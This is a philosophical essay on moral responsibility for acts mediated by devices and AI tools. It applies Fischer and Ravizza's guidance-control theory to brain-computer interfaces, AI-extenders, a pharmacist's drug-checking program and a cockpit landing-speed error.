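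Scientific American describes a hypothetical driver, Ms. Q, with a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The implant malfunctions, she has a sudden urge to swerve into a crowded bus stop, and she injures several people. Presumably she accepted the implant to treat her symptoms, not to give her urges about where to drive. The map in the vet's glovebox is more plausibly part of a mechanism of the vet's own, because the vet marked it herself and knows from fifteen years of driving how far to rely on it.

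Tesink, Douglas and colleagues ask in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* whether some AI-driven implants are moral agents distinct from the person whose brain they act on. If Ms. Q's implant were such an agent, her urge would be more like a passenger grabbing the wheel than a fault in her own brain, even though the implant was inside her skull.

### Acting through a brain-computer interface

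A brain-computer interface records a person's brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, describe a wheelchair whose user can make it go forward, stop, turn left or turn right by performing a different mental task for each command. The chair avoids obstacles by itself. With a speech interface, the user vividly imagines saying something, and software works out the words from both her brain signals and predictions about which words are likely to come next.

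These devices don't fit easily into Fischer and Ravizza's two stages, because the inner stage ends with a bodily movement and here the user doesn't move. Steinert et al. (2018) find a similar problem in law, which usually treats actions as bodily movements. They propose that the law count some, but not all, events produced through such interfaces as actions. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the inner stage could end when the user imagines speaking, which would make the interface part of the outer process. Or it could end with the spoken words, and then the interface would be part of a mechanism that she has to own.

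Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, favours treating the interface like any other complex tool when we assign blame. He rejects the idea that we must first find out whether it decoded the user's intentions correctly. An example on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog helps to show why. A user sends a brain-controlled robot out for groceries without thinking carefully enough about how to control it, and it runs down 40 people at the deli counter. The robot may have decoded her intention perfectly, since she did want groceries. We would blame her for carelessness, as we might blame someone who parks on a hill without the handbrake on.

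Decoding matters more in a case from Miller's *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*. A user plans to commit a crime later, and the interface mistakes the plan for a command to act now. Someone who relied on her limbs could have made the same plan and then changed her mind. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller explores whether we can avoid the conclusion that such users may deserve more blame than other people because of factors beyond their control. The ownership condition offers one way to avoid it. People take responsibility for a process in which they can reconsider a plan before acting on it, and this interface removed that step. If the user had no reason to expect this, she never took responsibility for the mechanism that produced the act, though she can still be to blame for the plan.

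Rainey describes two milder cases, both set during a long conference talk. In one, the thought "when will this end?" comes to a listener unbidden. In the other, she thinks it deliberately, out of frustration, but doesn't mean to say it. In both, her speech interface says it aloud. Rainey thinks it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the spoken words in either case, even though the device worked as designed. He concludes that users need a power beyond the ability to trigger the device, which he calls regulative control. But Fischer and Ravizza's own test may be enough without this addition. The rudeness of the remark was a reason not to say it, though hardly a reason not to think it. If we hold the process fixed, the device will voice the thought however strong the reasons for keeping quiet.

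Maslen and Rainey use "ownership" differently, for a person's relation to the content of her speech. A user owns a sentence if, knowing that the device helped to shape it, she would on reflection endorse it as fitting her character, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. She might own a sentence that the software mostly predicted, because the software had learned from things she had said and endorsed before. Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition on Otto's notebook also involves past endorsement. If she knew that the device sometimes went wrong, she could be to blame for letting it produce a cruel remark, but not for the remark's cruelty. Someone can therefore take responsibility for speaking through a device and still disown a particular sentence.

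### Three devices that help and three that harm

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask how devices could affect whether someone is a moral agent at all. They discuss AI-extenders, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term for AI tools that work as part of a user's thinking rather than as separate agents. On their account, a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. For each condition, they imagine one device that helps someone meet it and another that stops someone from doing so.

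| Condition | A device that enables | A device that undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has severe borderline personality disorder and can't control her impulses. A "smart" shirt improves her impulse control. | Reko uses an assistant app to plan his busy days. In time his choices come from the app. |
| Moral deliberation | Riku can't recognise other people's emotions, though he would like to respond to them. A helmet detects them for him. | Jari buys a memory enhancer. It starts to supply vivid memories of things that never happened, and he reasons from them. |
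| Motivation | Lisa is depressed and can't bring herself to do what she has decided is right. A pump releases chemicals that lift her mood and confidence. | Sari leaves hard moral decisions to a "moral enhancer". She comes to feel that its prompts aren't really hers and loses the motivation to act on them. |

Lisa's pump is awkwardly similar to Matilda's chip, since both women know what they ought to do but need a device to get them to do it. Telakivi and colleagues count the pump as enabling moral agency, though they admit motivation is probably harder to supply than impulse control or information about emotions. One difference is that the pump makes Lisa more confident and leaves her to act, whereas the chip produces a particular intention. But a large enough dose at the right moment might leave Lisa contributing as little to her action as Matilda does to hers.

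Telakivi and colleagues also describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates during attacks of anxiety. A smartwatch warns him that an attack is coming and reminds him how to calm down. They ask whether he now deserves less credit for behaving well, since it takes less effort. Taking responsibility for acting with the watch would make him a fair candidate for praise, but wouldn't determine how much he deserves.

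### Is the asymmetry principled?

Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in how they describe the six cases. They readily say that Mari and her shirt together form a moral agent. With Reko, it seems more natural to say that he is the agent and that the app prevents him from acting as one. Yet both cases involve a person and a device that does some of the person's thinking.

They defend the difference by separating cognition from agency. We might describe both Mari's shirt and Reko's app as parts of cognitive processes and still have reasons to draw the agent's boundary differently in the two cases. A moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so the things that provide those capacities are part of the agent. The shirt is included because it helps provide one of them, while the app is excluded because it takes one away from someone who already had it.

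Under this rule, whether a device is part of the agent doesn't depend on whether the person behaves well. Sari's enhancer at first leads her to do the right thing, but it counts as undermining her agency because her own motivation fades. If Mari used her new self-control to plan a careful fraud, the shirt would still be part of the agent who planned it.

However, the rule counts a device as part of the person only if it works, and we don't treat brains that way. When Inga misremembers an address, the mistake still belongs to her memory. Jari's enhancer worked well at first. If it was part of him when it brought back real events but became an outside obstacle when it invented them, he gets credit for its successes while none of its failures count as his. Telakivi and colleagues could reply that a capacity is a lasting feature, so one false memory wouldn't move the boundary. But enough false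 memories would, even if Jari went on using the device as before.

We can reach their verdicts without moving the agent's boundary. Suppose we count all three harmful devices as part of the agent and apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Jari's mechanism can't detect that an insult he "remembers" never happened, so it isn't receptive to the reason that matters. Reko no longer sees himself as the source of his choices, and Sari doesn't regard the prompts as hers, so both have trouble meeting the ownership condition. None of the three has the control that responsibility requires, though they may be responsible for having started to use the devices. The distinction between cognition and agency is sound, but it doesn't require us to see how a device performs before deciding whether it is part of the agent.

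### Tools that users can't inspect

People can't inspect their own brains, so taking responsibility for a mechanism can't require knowing how it works inside. Children learn the effects of their choices by making them and seeing how other people react. Adults know from experience that they forget names or make poor decisions late at night. The user of a device likewise needs evidence of what happens when she relies on it.

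The doctor with the coin has all the evidence she could want, because she knows both possible results and their odds. Users of AI tools rarely have as much. Telakivi and colleagues point out that people can easily use these tools without noticing them, although they often don't know how the tools work or affect them, and that the tools are far less predictable than a hammer or a paintbrush. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people may lack meaningful control if they aren't in a position to appreciate what a system can really do.

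Experience with a device may not teach its user what she needs to know about it. Maslen and Rainey note that people sometimes find out what they think by hearing themselves say it. A speech interface might supply a phrase that the user mistakes for what she had meant, so she wouldn't notice an error that could have taught her something about the device. A tool is more likely to qualify as part of a person's thinking if she uses it smoothly and without noticing it, but using it this way can also deprive her of the evidence she needs to take responsibility for acting with it.

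She can't make up for this by accepting everything in advance. Suppose Reko had ticked a box accepting full responsibility for whatever his assistant led him to do. He might then owe compensation if it caused harm, but he would have had no evidence about most of what he was accepting. His continued use of the app wouldn't show much either. Telakivi and colleagues say that how we judge users like him depends on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. They add that such devices may be addictive, that users may lose the skills they hand over, and that opting out gets harder as more of society relies on the technology.

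We can also trace responsibility back to the decision to use the tool. In a chapter of *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (edited by Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich), Rainey argues that tracing isn't enough for speech produced through a neural device, because it doesn't address what the person said. Tracing could still give a rough way to assign responsibility for the results of the speech. Similarly, if a user relies on a tool that she knows she doesn't understand, we can blame her for taking the risk without treating every output as her own doing.

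A reasonable requirement is that the user know roughly what kinds of mistakes a tool makes and how often, and have some way to notice or stop them. She would need new evidence whenever the supplier changed the tool. If the pharmacist has seen her program miss interactions with newly approved drugs, she can take responsibility for relying on a program that sometimes misses them. That doesn't automatically make her responsible for a program stuck on "safe". But if every fault counted as a new kind of mechanism, no user would ever be responsible for a failure. Whether she is responsible for a particular fault depends on what she had reason to expect. If the screen normally showed several warnings a day and had shown none for two weeks, she had a reason to check it.

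## Who is responsible when a process belongs to a whole crew and its equipment?

The pharmacist works alone at her screen, so if she and her program form one mechanism, nobody else could own it. On a ship's bridge or in a cockpit, several people contribute to one process, and sometimes none of them is at its centre. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responsibility depends partly on whether an act came from the agent's *own* mechanism. It isn't obvious what "own" means when the mechanism consists of two pilots, a card and some dials.

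Suppose a captain is flying an MD-80 while the first officer prepares the landing speeds. She misreads 121,600 pounds on the weight display as 101,600 and takes out the card for 102,000 pounds instead of 122,000. Both pilots set their speed markers from that card. The airline's checklist requires the captain to compare the card's weight with the display, but he is watching another aircraft ahead and says "checked" without looking. Landing speed rises roughly with the square root of weight, so the card gives about 117 knots instead of the 128 the aircraft needs. The aircraft comes down short of the runway, injuring several passengers.

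### Blaming the whole cockpit

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, argues that responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out. If an act needs both people and things, he thinks they carry it out together, as an "extended agency", and are jointly responsible. He doesn't claim that a machine could be responsible by itself. In his example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson grants that responsibility requires knowing what will happen and being free to choose, and that only the two people met these conditions. But responsibility also requires that the deed took place, and the murder took both people and the car. He concludes that the responsibility belongs to all three as a whole.

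Hanson first defended joint responsibility in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), where he treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Hanson's later argument is more careful, because it requires awareness and free choice somewhere in the system, but it has a similar gap, since something can be necessary for people to be responsible without sharing their responsibility. A woman can't be a widow unless her husband has died, but she is the widow, not the couple. Likewise, two people can't be responsible for running someone down unless a car hit him, but this doesn't make the car part of what is responsible.

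Hanson's criterion also includes too much. The murder couldn't have happened without the victim, who ran into the street, so he would be part of the extended agency responsible for his own death. Hanson leaves out things like gravity and the make of the car because they are constant or make little difference, but neither is true of the victim.

Hanson gives two answers to the objection that cars can't share responsibility because nobody punishes them. The first is that we decide what someone deserves only after deciding that she is responsible, as when a court settles guilt before the penalty. The second is that some penalties are best understood as punishing a relationship. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up the combination of driver and car, both of which were necessary for the offence. A parent does the same when taking a toy from a child who misuses it.

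Heersmink calls this a valuable insight but points out that only the human part suffers, since it makes no difference to a car whether anyone drives it. The suspension also bars the driver from driving any car, while her husband may still drive hers, which would be strange if the court were punishing her relationship with the car.

Hanson argues more convincingly that being punishable isn't what makes someone responsible, since a murderer who has died is still responsible for the murder although nobody can punish him. But on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a responsible agent must also see itself as a fair target for resentment and gratitude, and a cockpit as a whole has no view of itself.

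Hanson also argues that joint responsibility explains why a woman has more responsibility when driving a car than when riding a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same careful person each time, so he thinks the difference must lie in three different extended agencies. But a simpler explanation is that more depends on what she does.

His argument is stronger for computer systems that learn, where it may become impossible to tell which part of a result came from the people and which from the machine. He thinks we must then hold the whole system responsible, much as we hold a person responsible without separating the effects of her genes from those of her childhood. However, being unable to find out who did what doesn't show that the whole system did it. And in the cockpit we know who did what. If we blame the cockpit as a whole, we reach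 the same verdict whether the captain skipped the check or made it carefully with a faulty display, but an investigator has to distinguish these cases.

### A person at the centre

Heersmink accepts that a person and a tool can form one agent, but only if the person is in control. He defines an agent as something that can form intentions and carry them out. A person's prefrontal cortex helps produce her intentions, but we usually call the whole person the agent because she also needs the rest of her body to form them and act. Heersmink extends this reasoning to tools that people use without thinking about them, such as a blind man's cane. For Heersmink, Otto and his notebook form one agent because Otto uses information he wrote down himself to achieve his own goals. A large laboratory may have no central person whose intentions the experiments carry out, and then Heersmink doesn't count it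 as an agent.

Even when a person and a tool form one agent, he holds only the person responsible for what that agent does. Giere thinks the humans in such systems are the only agents. Which of them is right makes little difference to who is responsible.

Heersmink's main example is Apple Maps, which replaced Google Maps on Apple's devices in 2012. It directed drivers heading for an airport in Alaska onto a taxiway across from the runway, and drivers heading for the Australian town of Mildura into a national park. Apple removed the senior executive in charge of the software. Heersmink thinks this made sense, but he thinks users are also accountable to some degree, since they should be a little sceptical when an app sends them onto a taxiway. Blaming the system of driver and app seems unintelligible to him, because the app has no intentions and doesn't respond to threats of punishment.

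This example already involves two responsible people, and neither is at the centre of the other's activity. Heersmink also argues that on Hutchins' ship, if a sailor forgets to calibrate his sight and the ship hits a rock, the sailor, the navigator and the captain may all be responsible, depending on the navy's rules. If the sight malfunctions, Heersmink would blame none of them, because the accident was beyond human control. That conclusion seems hasty, since a plotter who ignored an unusually large triangle on the chart could be at fault even though the sight was broken.

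In the cockpit, the captain is the obvious candidate for a central controller because he is in command. But treating the first officer as his tool, like Otto's notebook, would ignore that she chose the card herself and could have chosen the right one. We might instead call her the central controller while she prepares the speeds and him the central controller while he flies, but then we are only asking who did what.

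Wachowski (2018), in a commentary on Heersmink's paper, argues that people and instruments in systems like Hutchins' are equally important components of one mechanism, rather than a human part that does the real thinking and instruments attached to it. He doesn't dispute Heersmink's main claim about which systems are agents. He may be right about how a cockpit works, but we wouldn't resent a fuel pump for failing, even though it can matter as much as a pilot to whether an aircraft stays in the air.

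### Does agency depend on consciousness?

Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, gives another reason for holding only the person responsible. She accepts that thinking can extend into tools but denies that agency does. On her account, acting autonomously depends on conscious experience, including the feeling of being the one who acts, and intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something. In a system of one person and one device, only the person has these, so Otto is the one who decides to go to the museum, even though part of his memory may be on paper.

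Chalmers himself thinks consciousness stays inside the head, even though beliefs may not. Roughly, he argues that conscious information must be directly available to guide whatever a person does, but Otto must see an entry in his notebook before he can use it.

Tomczyk needs a further step to reach a conclusion about agency. A person is conscious because of what happens in her brain, but we still say that *she* acts, not her brain. So a whole can be an agent even if only one part of it produces consciousness. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition links consciousness to agency better, because an agent must see itself as the source of its actions, which plausibly requires consciousness.

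The missed check also shows that responsibility can't require the experience of acting at every moment. The captain was thinking about the aircraft ahead and had no experience of deciding not to look. If he could be responsible only for what he consciously experienced doing, being careless would be enough to excuse him. The requirement is more believable if it means that he must be the kind of being that has such experiences. That rules out the card and the dials, but both pilots qualify, so it doesn't help us choose between the captain and the first officer.

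In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Tomczyk argues that groups, and systems of people and machines, can be agents in the enactivist sense. Enactivists explain cognition through a living thing's active dealings with its surroundings. For them, an agent is a distinct individual that is the source of its own activity and regulates that activity by norms. Tomczyk distinguishes this from agency based on intentions, which philosophers connect with credit and blame. So even if a cockpit is an agent in the enactivist sense, that does not show it is responsible for anything.

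### Many small contributions

Another possibility is that everyone and everything that contributed shares the responsibility. Floridi's *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012) discusses cases in which actions that are morally neutral or negligible on their own add up to a morally important result. For example, Britain's Co-operative Bank offered credit cards linked to charities. The charity received £15 for each new account, £2.50 more if the customer used the card within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. A customer who used the card within six months and spent £2,000 would bring in £22.50. Between 1994 and 2007, the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million.

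Floridi compares this with knowledge that two people have only between them. One knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and the other knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they could work it out. Heersmink objects that the two people produce new knowledge, whereas the donations just add up. He is right about the difference, but Floridi needs only a total large enough to matter morally, and donations can add up to that. A bigger problem is that the customers' actions don't look neutral, because many presumably chose an Oxfam card to help Oxfam.

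Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, asks who is responsible when agents together cause something that none of them intended. Suppose Alice intends one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third. If neither of them intended that result, and responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible. Floridi proposes that every agent that causally contributed should be fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, although there can be grounds for overriding this. He takes the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that someone may have to pay for harm even if she was not at fault.

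In the cockpit case, the proposal makes both pilots and the airline fully responsible until someone shows otherwise. It might also include the autopilot, since Floridi allows for artificial agents. This could be a good way to get everyone involved to prevent the next accident, which fits Floridi's aim of shifting the focus from punishing and rewarding individuals to reducing harm. But the proposal doesn't tell us who had control, so it can't replace guidance control. It also isn't meant for cases like this one, because saying "checked" without looking is already an individual wrong. Floridi thinks that when a bad result is just the sum of individual wrongs, dividing the blame may be difficult in practice but raises no conceptual problem.

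### Groups that respond to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's test, which asks whether an agent responds to reasons, can be applied to groups. In *Socializing Responsibility*, Levy (2018) suggests looking for responsiveness to reasons wherever it occurs, instead of starting with a person and asking whether she has it. He would count whatever has it as the agent, even if that turns out to be several people, or people together with artifacts.

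Levy adapts an example from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into murdering Ms. White. In his version, each neuroscientist responds to only a small part of the information, so neither they nor Plum understand what they are helping to bring about. Their combined responses might still show the pattern Fischer and Ravizza require. Levy thinks the system of Plum and the neuroscientists would then be an agent we could hold to account, for instance by dissolving it.

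We can test the cockpit in the same way. If we hold the pilots, their instruments and their procedures fixed, and suppose there had been a truck on the runway, one of the pilots would probably have seen it and they would have climbed away. Together, the pilots and their equipment respond to a wide range of reasons, probably more reliably than either pilot alone. But if we also hold fixed the wrong card and the skipped check, the speeds stay the same however heavy the aircraft is. The larger mechanism then has the same gap as the pharmacist and her stuck program.

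Each pilot also passes the test individually, so we don't need a composite agent to find someone responsible. Levy allows that a group and its members can both be responsive, and he admits that few real groups may have all the necessary powers. He also sets aside ownership, the condition a cockpit has most trouble meeting. An airline is a better candidate because it can declare that it answers for its crews, keep records of their mistakes and change its procedures.

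The two pilots may fly with other people the next day, and then the group no longer exists for anyone to blame. Levy grants that composite agents can be short-lived, but he replies that we also sometimes blame people who have died. We do, but unlike a person who has died, the cockpit could not have taken responsibility for its mechanism even while it existed.

In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) goes further than Levy and treats individual responsibility as a special case that derives from social practices. He draws on feminist accounts of relational autonomy, which hold that relationships and social conditions support people's ability to govern themselves but can also impair it. On Tomczyk's reading, a community gives the status of autonomous agent to people who meet the conditions set by its practices, and their sense of agency develops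 as a result.

Part of this fits Fischer and Ravizza's theory, since children come to see themselves as responsible partly because other people treat them that way. It also fits pilots, who learn in training what they will have to answer for. But a community can give this status to the wrong things. Hanson mentions that people in the Middle Ages flogged or destroyed bells used to summon crowds to an uprising. Punishing the bells did not make them responsible. If a community blamed cockpits, we would still have to ask whether a cockpit has the features that make blame appropriate.

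### Can two pilots own one mechanism?

Taking responsibility for a mechanism consists of attitudes that a person has towards herself, and another person can have the same attitudes at the same time. Fischer and Ravizza's three requirements don't seem to rule out two owners, but each would have to accept more than someone working alone.

The first officer would have to see that her actions take effect through the captain. When she reads out 117, he sets his marker to 117 and flies accordingly. She would also have to accept that people may blame her for missing his mistakes when catching them is part of her job. And she would need evidence about how the shared process goes wrong. For example, repeating the speeds aloud exposes a misheard number but not a wrong card. If she has never flown with this captain before, most of her evidence will have to come from training and standard procedures,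 which make a stranger's behaviour fairly predictable.

The card can't accept any of this. Telakivi and colleagues mark the difference with notation from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. A[E] stands for one extended agent, a person A using an AI-extender E, whereas A+E would stand for a group of two agents. Using an extender isn't collaboration, because the extender isn't autonomous. In these terms, the pilots form a group, and both use the card.

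But suppose the captain regards the speeds as entirely the first officer's business and accepts no blame for them. If two people own a shared mechanism only when both accept it, his refusal excuses her as well as him. If each person's acceptance counts only for that person, his refusal excuses only him, which is still too generous. The trainee pharmacist had the same easy excuse, and we can answer it the same way, by judging what the captain did from his own deliberation. He knew he was supposed to look, and he said he had.

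It is also doubtful that the pilots share a single mechanism. For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism leads to a particular person's movement. The process that led the captain to handle the throttles as he did included the first officer's reading of the card. The process that led her to choose that card had finished before he set his marker. The two processes are connected, but they aren't the same. There would be a single mechanism only if landing the aircraft were one act that the pilots performed together, and Fischer and Ravizza designed their account for the acts of individuals.

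We can hold both pilots responsible without a shared mechanism. If she had taken out the right card, or if he had looked at the display, the aircraft would have reached the runway. Under Fischer and Ravizza's account of consequences, each can be responsible for the accident because it depended on what each of them did. They needn't have half the responsibility each. Levy notes that people may be able to share responsibility without anyone having less of it. They may still deserve different amounts of blame, because she misread a digit, which may have been an honest slip, while he reported a check he hadn't made.

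The result changes if the airline's checklist did not include the weight. The captain would then have done everything his job required, and unless the speeds looked odd to him, he would have had no particular reason to compare the card with the display. Levy argues that people who lack the information they need, through no fault of their own, are blameless whether or not there is some larger entity to blame, and that often nobody is responsible for a bad state of affairs. So even if the harm seems out of proportion to anything either pilot did wrong, it does not follow that the cockpit is to blame. If anyone is to blame for the missing check, it is more likely the people who wrote the checklist.

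## Can moral reasons settle where the mechanism ends?

We could assess both pilots without deciding whether the speed card was part of anyone's thinking. The pharmacist's case is harder, because the finding about her control depends on whether her mechanism includes the program. Defenders of extended and embedded cognition can agree on what the screen showed and how she reacted to it, yet disagree on this point. The philosophers Matthew Barker and Mark Sprevak have argued that we cannot currently choose between the two views by experiment or by asking which explains things better. Some philosophers therefore say that we should adopt whichever view has better moral consequences.

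In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) criticise the use of moral reasons to argue for extended cognition. Much of the discussion goes back to a principle Neil Levy proposed in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*.

### Interfering with a tool

Levy's ethical parity principle has a strong and a weak version. According to the strong version, the mind extends into its surroundings, so changing something a person thinks with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with changing her brain. According to the weak version, the two changes are on a par only as far as our reasons for objecting to the change in her brain also apply to the change in her surroundings. This version makes no claim about where the mind is.

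Vold (2018), in *Overcoming Deadlock*, illustrates the strong version by comparing the theft of Otto's notebook to a kick in the head. But the weak version gives a similar result, because either the theft or the kick might cost Otto information he can't recover and leave him unable to get around alone. The comparison is limited, since only the kick would hurt. Levy accepts extended cognition, but he concedes that people who reject it can use the weak version to give tools equal protection.

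*Against Strong Ethical Parity*, by Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, denies that theories like extended cognition support ethical parity, but allows that there may be another reason to treat tools and brains alike. Its argument relies heavily on replaceability, an emphasis that Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) questions. Replaceability clearly matters to some extent, since Otto would lose much less if his notebook were destroyed and he had a photocopy at home. But a kick in the head would still be an assault even if doctors could regrow the damaged brain tissue in a week.

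The principle also applies to brains. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy argues that interventions in the brain aren't especially problematic just because they are internal. In a later talk, *Cognitive Enhancement*, he defends the claim that only the effect on the agent matters morally, not the means of changing her mind. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so leave her with less control over the results. Matilda's chip seems to be an example. A friend might also have got her to leave the dance, but she could have argued with the friend. Levy could answer that the two interventions therefore affect her differently. That would save the principle, but we would then have to look closely at each intervention before calling any two on a par.

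Suppose a hacker, rather than a fault, had left the pharmacist's program stuck on "safe". On the strong version, his act was comparable to tampering with her brain. On the weak version, he wronged her in some of the same ways, because he deceived her and used her to harm a patient. Both versions help us judge the hacker, but neither settles whether she had guidance control when she dispensed the drugs.

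### Four moral arguments for the extended view

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza openly choose between the two views on moral grounds. They write that if metaphysics can't settle the question, what seems ethically preferable "can be also taken as the description of the states of fact". In *Mind embedded or extended*, Lavazza also calls the extended approach "morally as well as socially more desirable". In 2022 Guido Cassinadri criticised four of their arguments, on legitimate interventions, extended agency, better protection and better treatment. His basic reply to all four is that the extended view looks morally better only because its supporters add moral assumptions of their own.

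The argument from **legitimate interventions** builds on the idea that brains and tools can be parts of the same mind. If they are, we can't condemn a change to someone's brain merely because it is internal. But treating brains and tools alike could mean being more relaxed about implants or stricter about notebooks, and we need a further moral view to choose between these. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe an app that supplies facts about women's basketball and has a bug. If the app is part of the user's mind, its maker alters her mind by fixing the bug, yet the fix seems acceptable even if nobody asks her first. But it isn't acceptable to secretly change an address in Otto's notebook so that he goes to the wrong street. The fix helps the basketball fan get the correct facts she wants, while the false address stops Otto from getting where he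 wants to go. This explains the difference whether or not the app and the notebook are parts of their users' minds.

According to the argument from **extended agency**, counting tools as part of a person gives a better picture of what she can do. Farina and Lavazza also adopt Robert Clowes's related argument that on the embedded view our minds seem to drain away into our devices, whereas on the extended view we take the devices into ourselves. Cassinadri and Fasoli object that this makes the extended view preferable only if depending on outside help is a defect. They call that assumption ableist and point out that everyone's independence depends on a history of support. We don't think less of a violinist, for example, for needing a violin to perform.

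The case for better protection is strongest for people who rely heavily on their surroundings. Vold recounts Zoe Drayson and Andy Clark's example of a group of people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis who lived alone successfully, although their test scores suggested that they needed full-time care. They had filled their homes with labels, notes and photographs marked with names, and kept important things where they could see them. Moving people with Alzheimer's out of their homes often makes them much worse, and Drayson and Clark compare such a move to new brain damage.

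Someone who holds the embedded view can also argue for leaving these people at home because they will lose abilities if they move. Drayson and Clark reply that we are less likely to protect the labels if we regard them as mere aids. They may be right about how people would react, but even a false belief can make people more careful, so this doesn't show that the labels are part of anyone's mind.

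The argument from **better treatment** concerns how we value different kinds of help. Therapists can try to restore a damaged brain function or compensate for it with tools. Drayson and Clark say that on the embedded view, only restoring the function really repairs the mind, so compensation is always second best. Caroline King makes a similar argument about Dana, who has a learning disability. Dana struggles to compare her options in her head, but she decides as well as anyone when she can draw a diagram. King thinks the embedded view gives Dana less credit because it assigns part of the work to the diagram.

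Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that King assumes, without much defence, that giving people less credit for cognitive work marginalises them. We can also praise Dana and describe her accurately. Speed bugs help a crew land safely without improving the pilots' own memories. Similarly, Dana makes good decisions with her diagram whether or not it has changed what she can do without one, and a school can value those decisions and let her use the diagram.

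Farina and Lavazza have since repeated that they find the extended view more inclusive, but Cassinadri's reply seems right. A simpler problem with their method is that a view's moral benefits are no reason to believe it is true. It would be better for the patient if the two drugs were safe together, but that gives the pharmacist no reason to believe they are.

### The circle

Using ethics to locate the *mechanism* creates another problem, because the mechanism is supposed to help explain why someone is responsible. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess applicants and finds that it discriminates. They say that on the embedded view, the focus is on the system's developer, because Janet was using an opaque tool. On the extended view, the biased decisions came from Janet's own cognitive apparatus, so she seems responsible for them.

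Fischer and Ravizza's test tends to give the opposite result. Suppose the system ranks every woman near the bottom. If the mechanism includes both Janet and the system, and we hold both fixed, she rejects women however well qualified they are, so this wide mechanism doesn't respond to their qualifications, which are the reason that matters. If the mechanism includes only Janet, we can vary the rankings. She would have chosen a qualified woman if the system had ranked her highly, so Janet's own judgement is responsive. Clowes and colleagues reach a different result because they draw on the idea that we are typically responsible for what our cognitive apparatus produces, whereas guidance control also requires that apparatus to respond to reasons. The same classification can therefore count for or against Janet, depending on which theory of responsibility we combine it with, much as Cassinadri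 would expect.

Suppose an employment tribunal feels that Janet shouldn't escape blame. It adopts the narrow boundary because that gives her control, then argues that she is responsible because her mechanism, drawn this way, responds to reasons. Another tribunal that felt sorry for her could adopt the wide boundary and defend the opposite verdict equally well. Neither tribunal has given a reason for its verdict, because each chose the boundary to fit a verdict it had already reached.

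Telakivi and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning when they suggest that whatever provides the capacities of a moral agent belongs to the agent. Their proposal is less obviously circular, since they list the capacities in advance and someone can have them without being to blame for a particular act. But we need to know whether someone has those capacities before we can hold her responsible. If a device belongs to her because it helps make her a moral agent, we can't then use the fact that it belongs to her as evidence that she is one.

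Philosophers legitimately use verdicts to test theories. Fischer, for instance, relies on our confidence that Frank played the banjo freely. We could likewise collect clear cases, find a general rule for boundaries that fits them, and apply it to unclear cases such as Janet's. This wouldn't be circular in the same way as the tribunals' method, because the rule might give a verdict we didn't expect or want, and their method never could. But Fischer and Ravizza offer no such rule, and clear cases are scarce when a machine does part of the work.

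### Who can fairly be expected to check?

A more modest proposal would use a moral judgement about whether we can fairly expect a person to check a tool, but not a verdict about blame. If we can fairly expect her to check it, we might count the tool as part of her circumstances, and otherwise as part of her mechanism.

Suppose the pharmacist handles 200 prescriptions a day, and looking up each one by hand would leave patients waiting for urgent medicine. If her program had always seemed reliable, it would be unfair to expect her to check every result, so the program would be part of her mechanism. If the program got stuck on "safe", that mechanism would not respond to the danger, and she would lack control. But if the program had given none of its usual warnings for two weeks, we could expect her to check. The program would then be part of her circumstances, and her own judgement would pass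 the test.

These verdicts are plausible. The proposal also partly avoids the circle, because we can decide before any patient is harmed what checks to expect. A regulator could consider how long a check takes, how often the program fails and how bad its mistakes are, without asking whether this pharmacist is to blame.

However, the boundary now contributes very little. We already have a reason to blame her if she carelessly skipped a check we could fairly expect, and a reason to excuse her if we couldn't fairly expect one. The proposal also gives odd results about what the mechanism is. Suppose two pharmacists glance at identical screens and dispense identical drugs, but the second works in a shop with half the staff it needs, so we might expect only the first to check. The proposal would then make the program part of the process leading to the second pharmacist's act but not the first's,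 even though the two processes ran in the same way.

Fairness seems better suited to judging what someone should have known and how much blame she deserves. Moral concerns can also help us choose which act to judge, such as a commander's decision to launch a weapon or her earlier decision to buy it. That choice affects which mechanism we examine, but not whether that mechanism passes the test.

### Could we do without a boundary?

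We would not need to settle where the mechanism ends if the answer made no difference. Telakivi and colleagues read Clowes, Smart and Heersmink as claiming that reclassifying a device changes none of the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation. But Clowes and colleagues conclude only that "some ethical concerns survive" the change, and they present Janet's case as a sign that the classification has important consequences.

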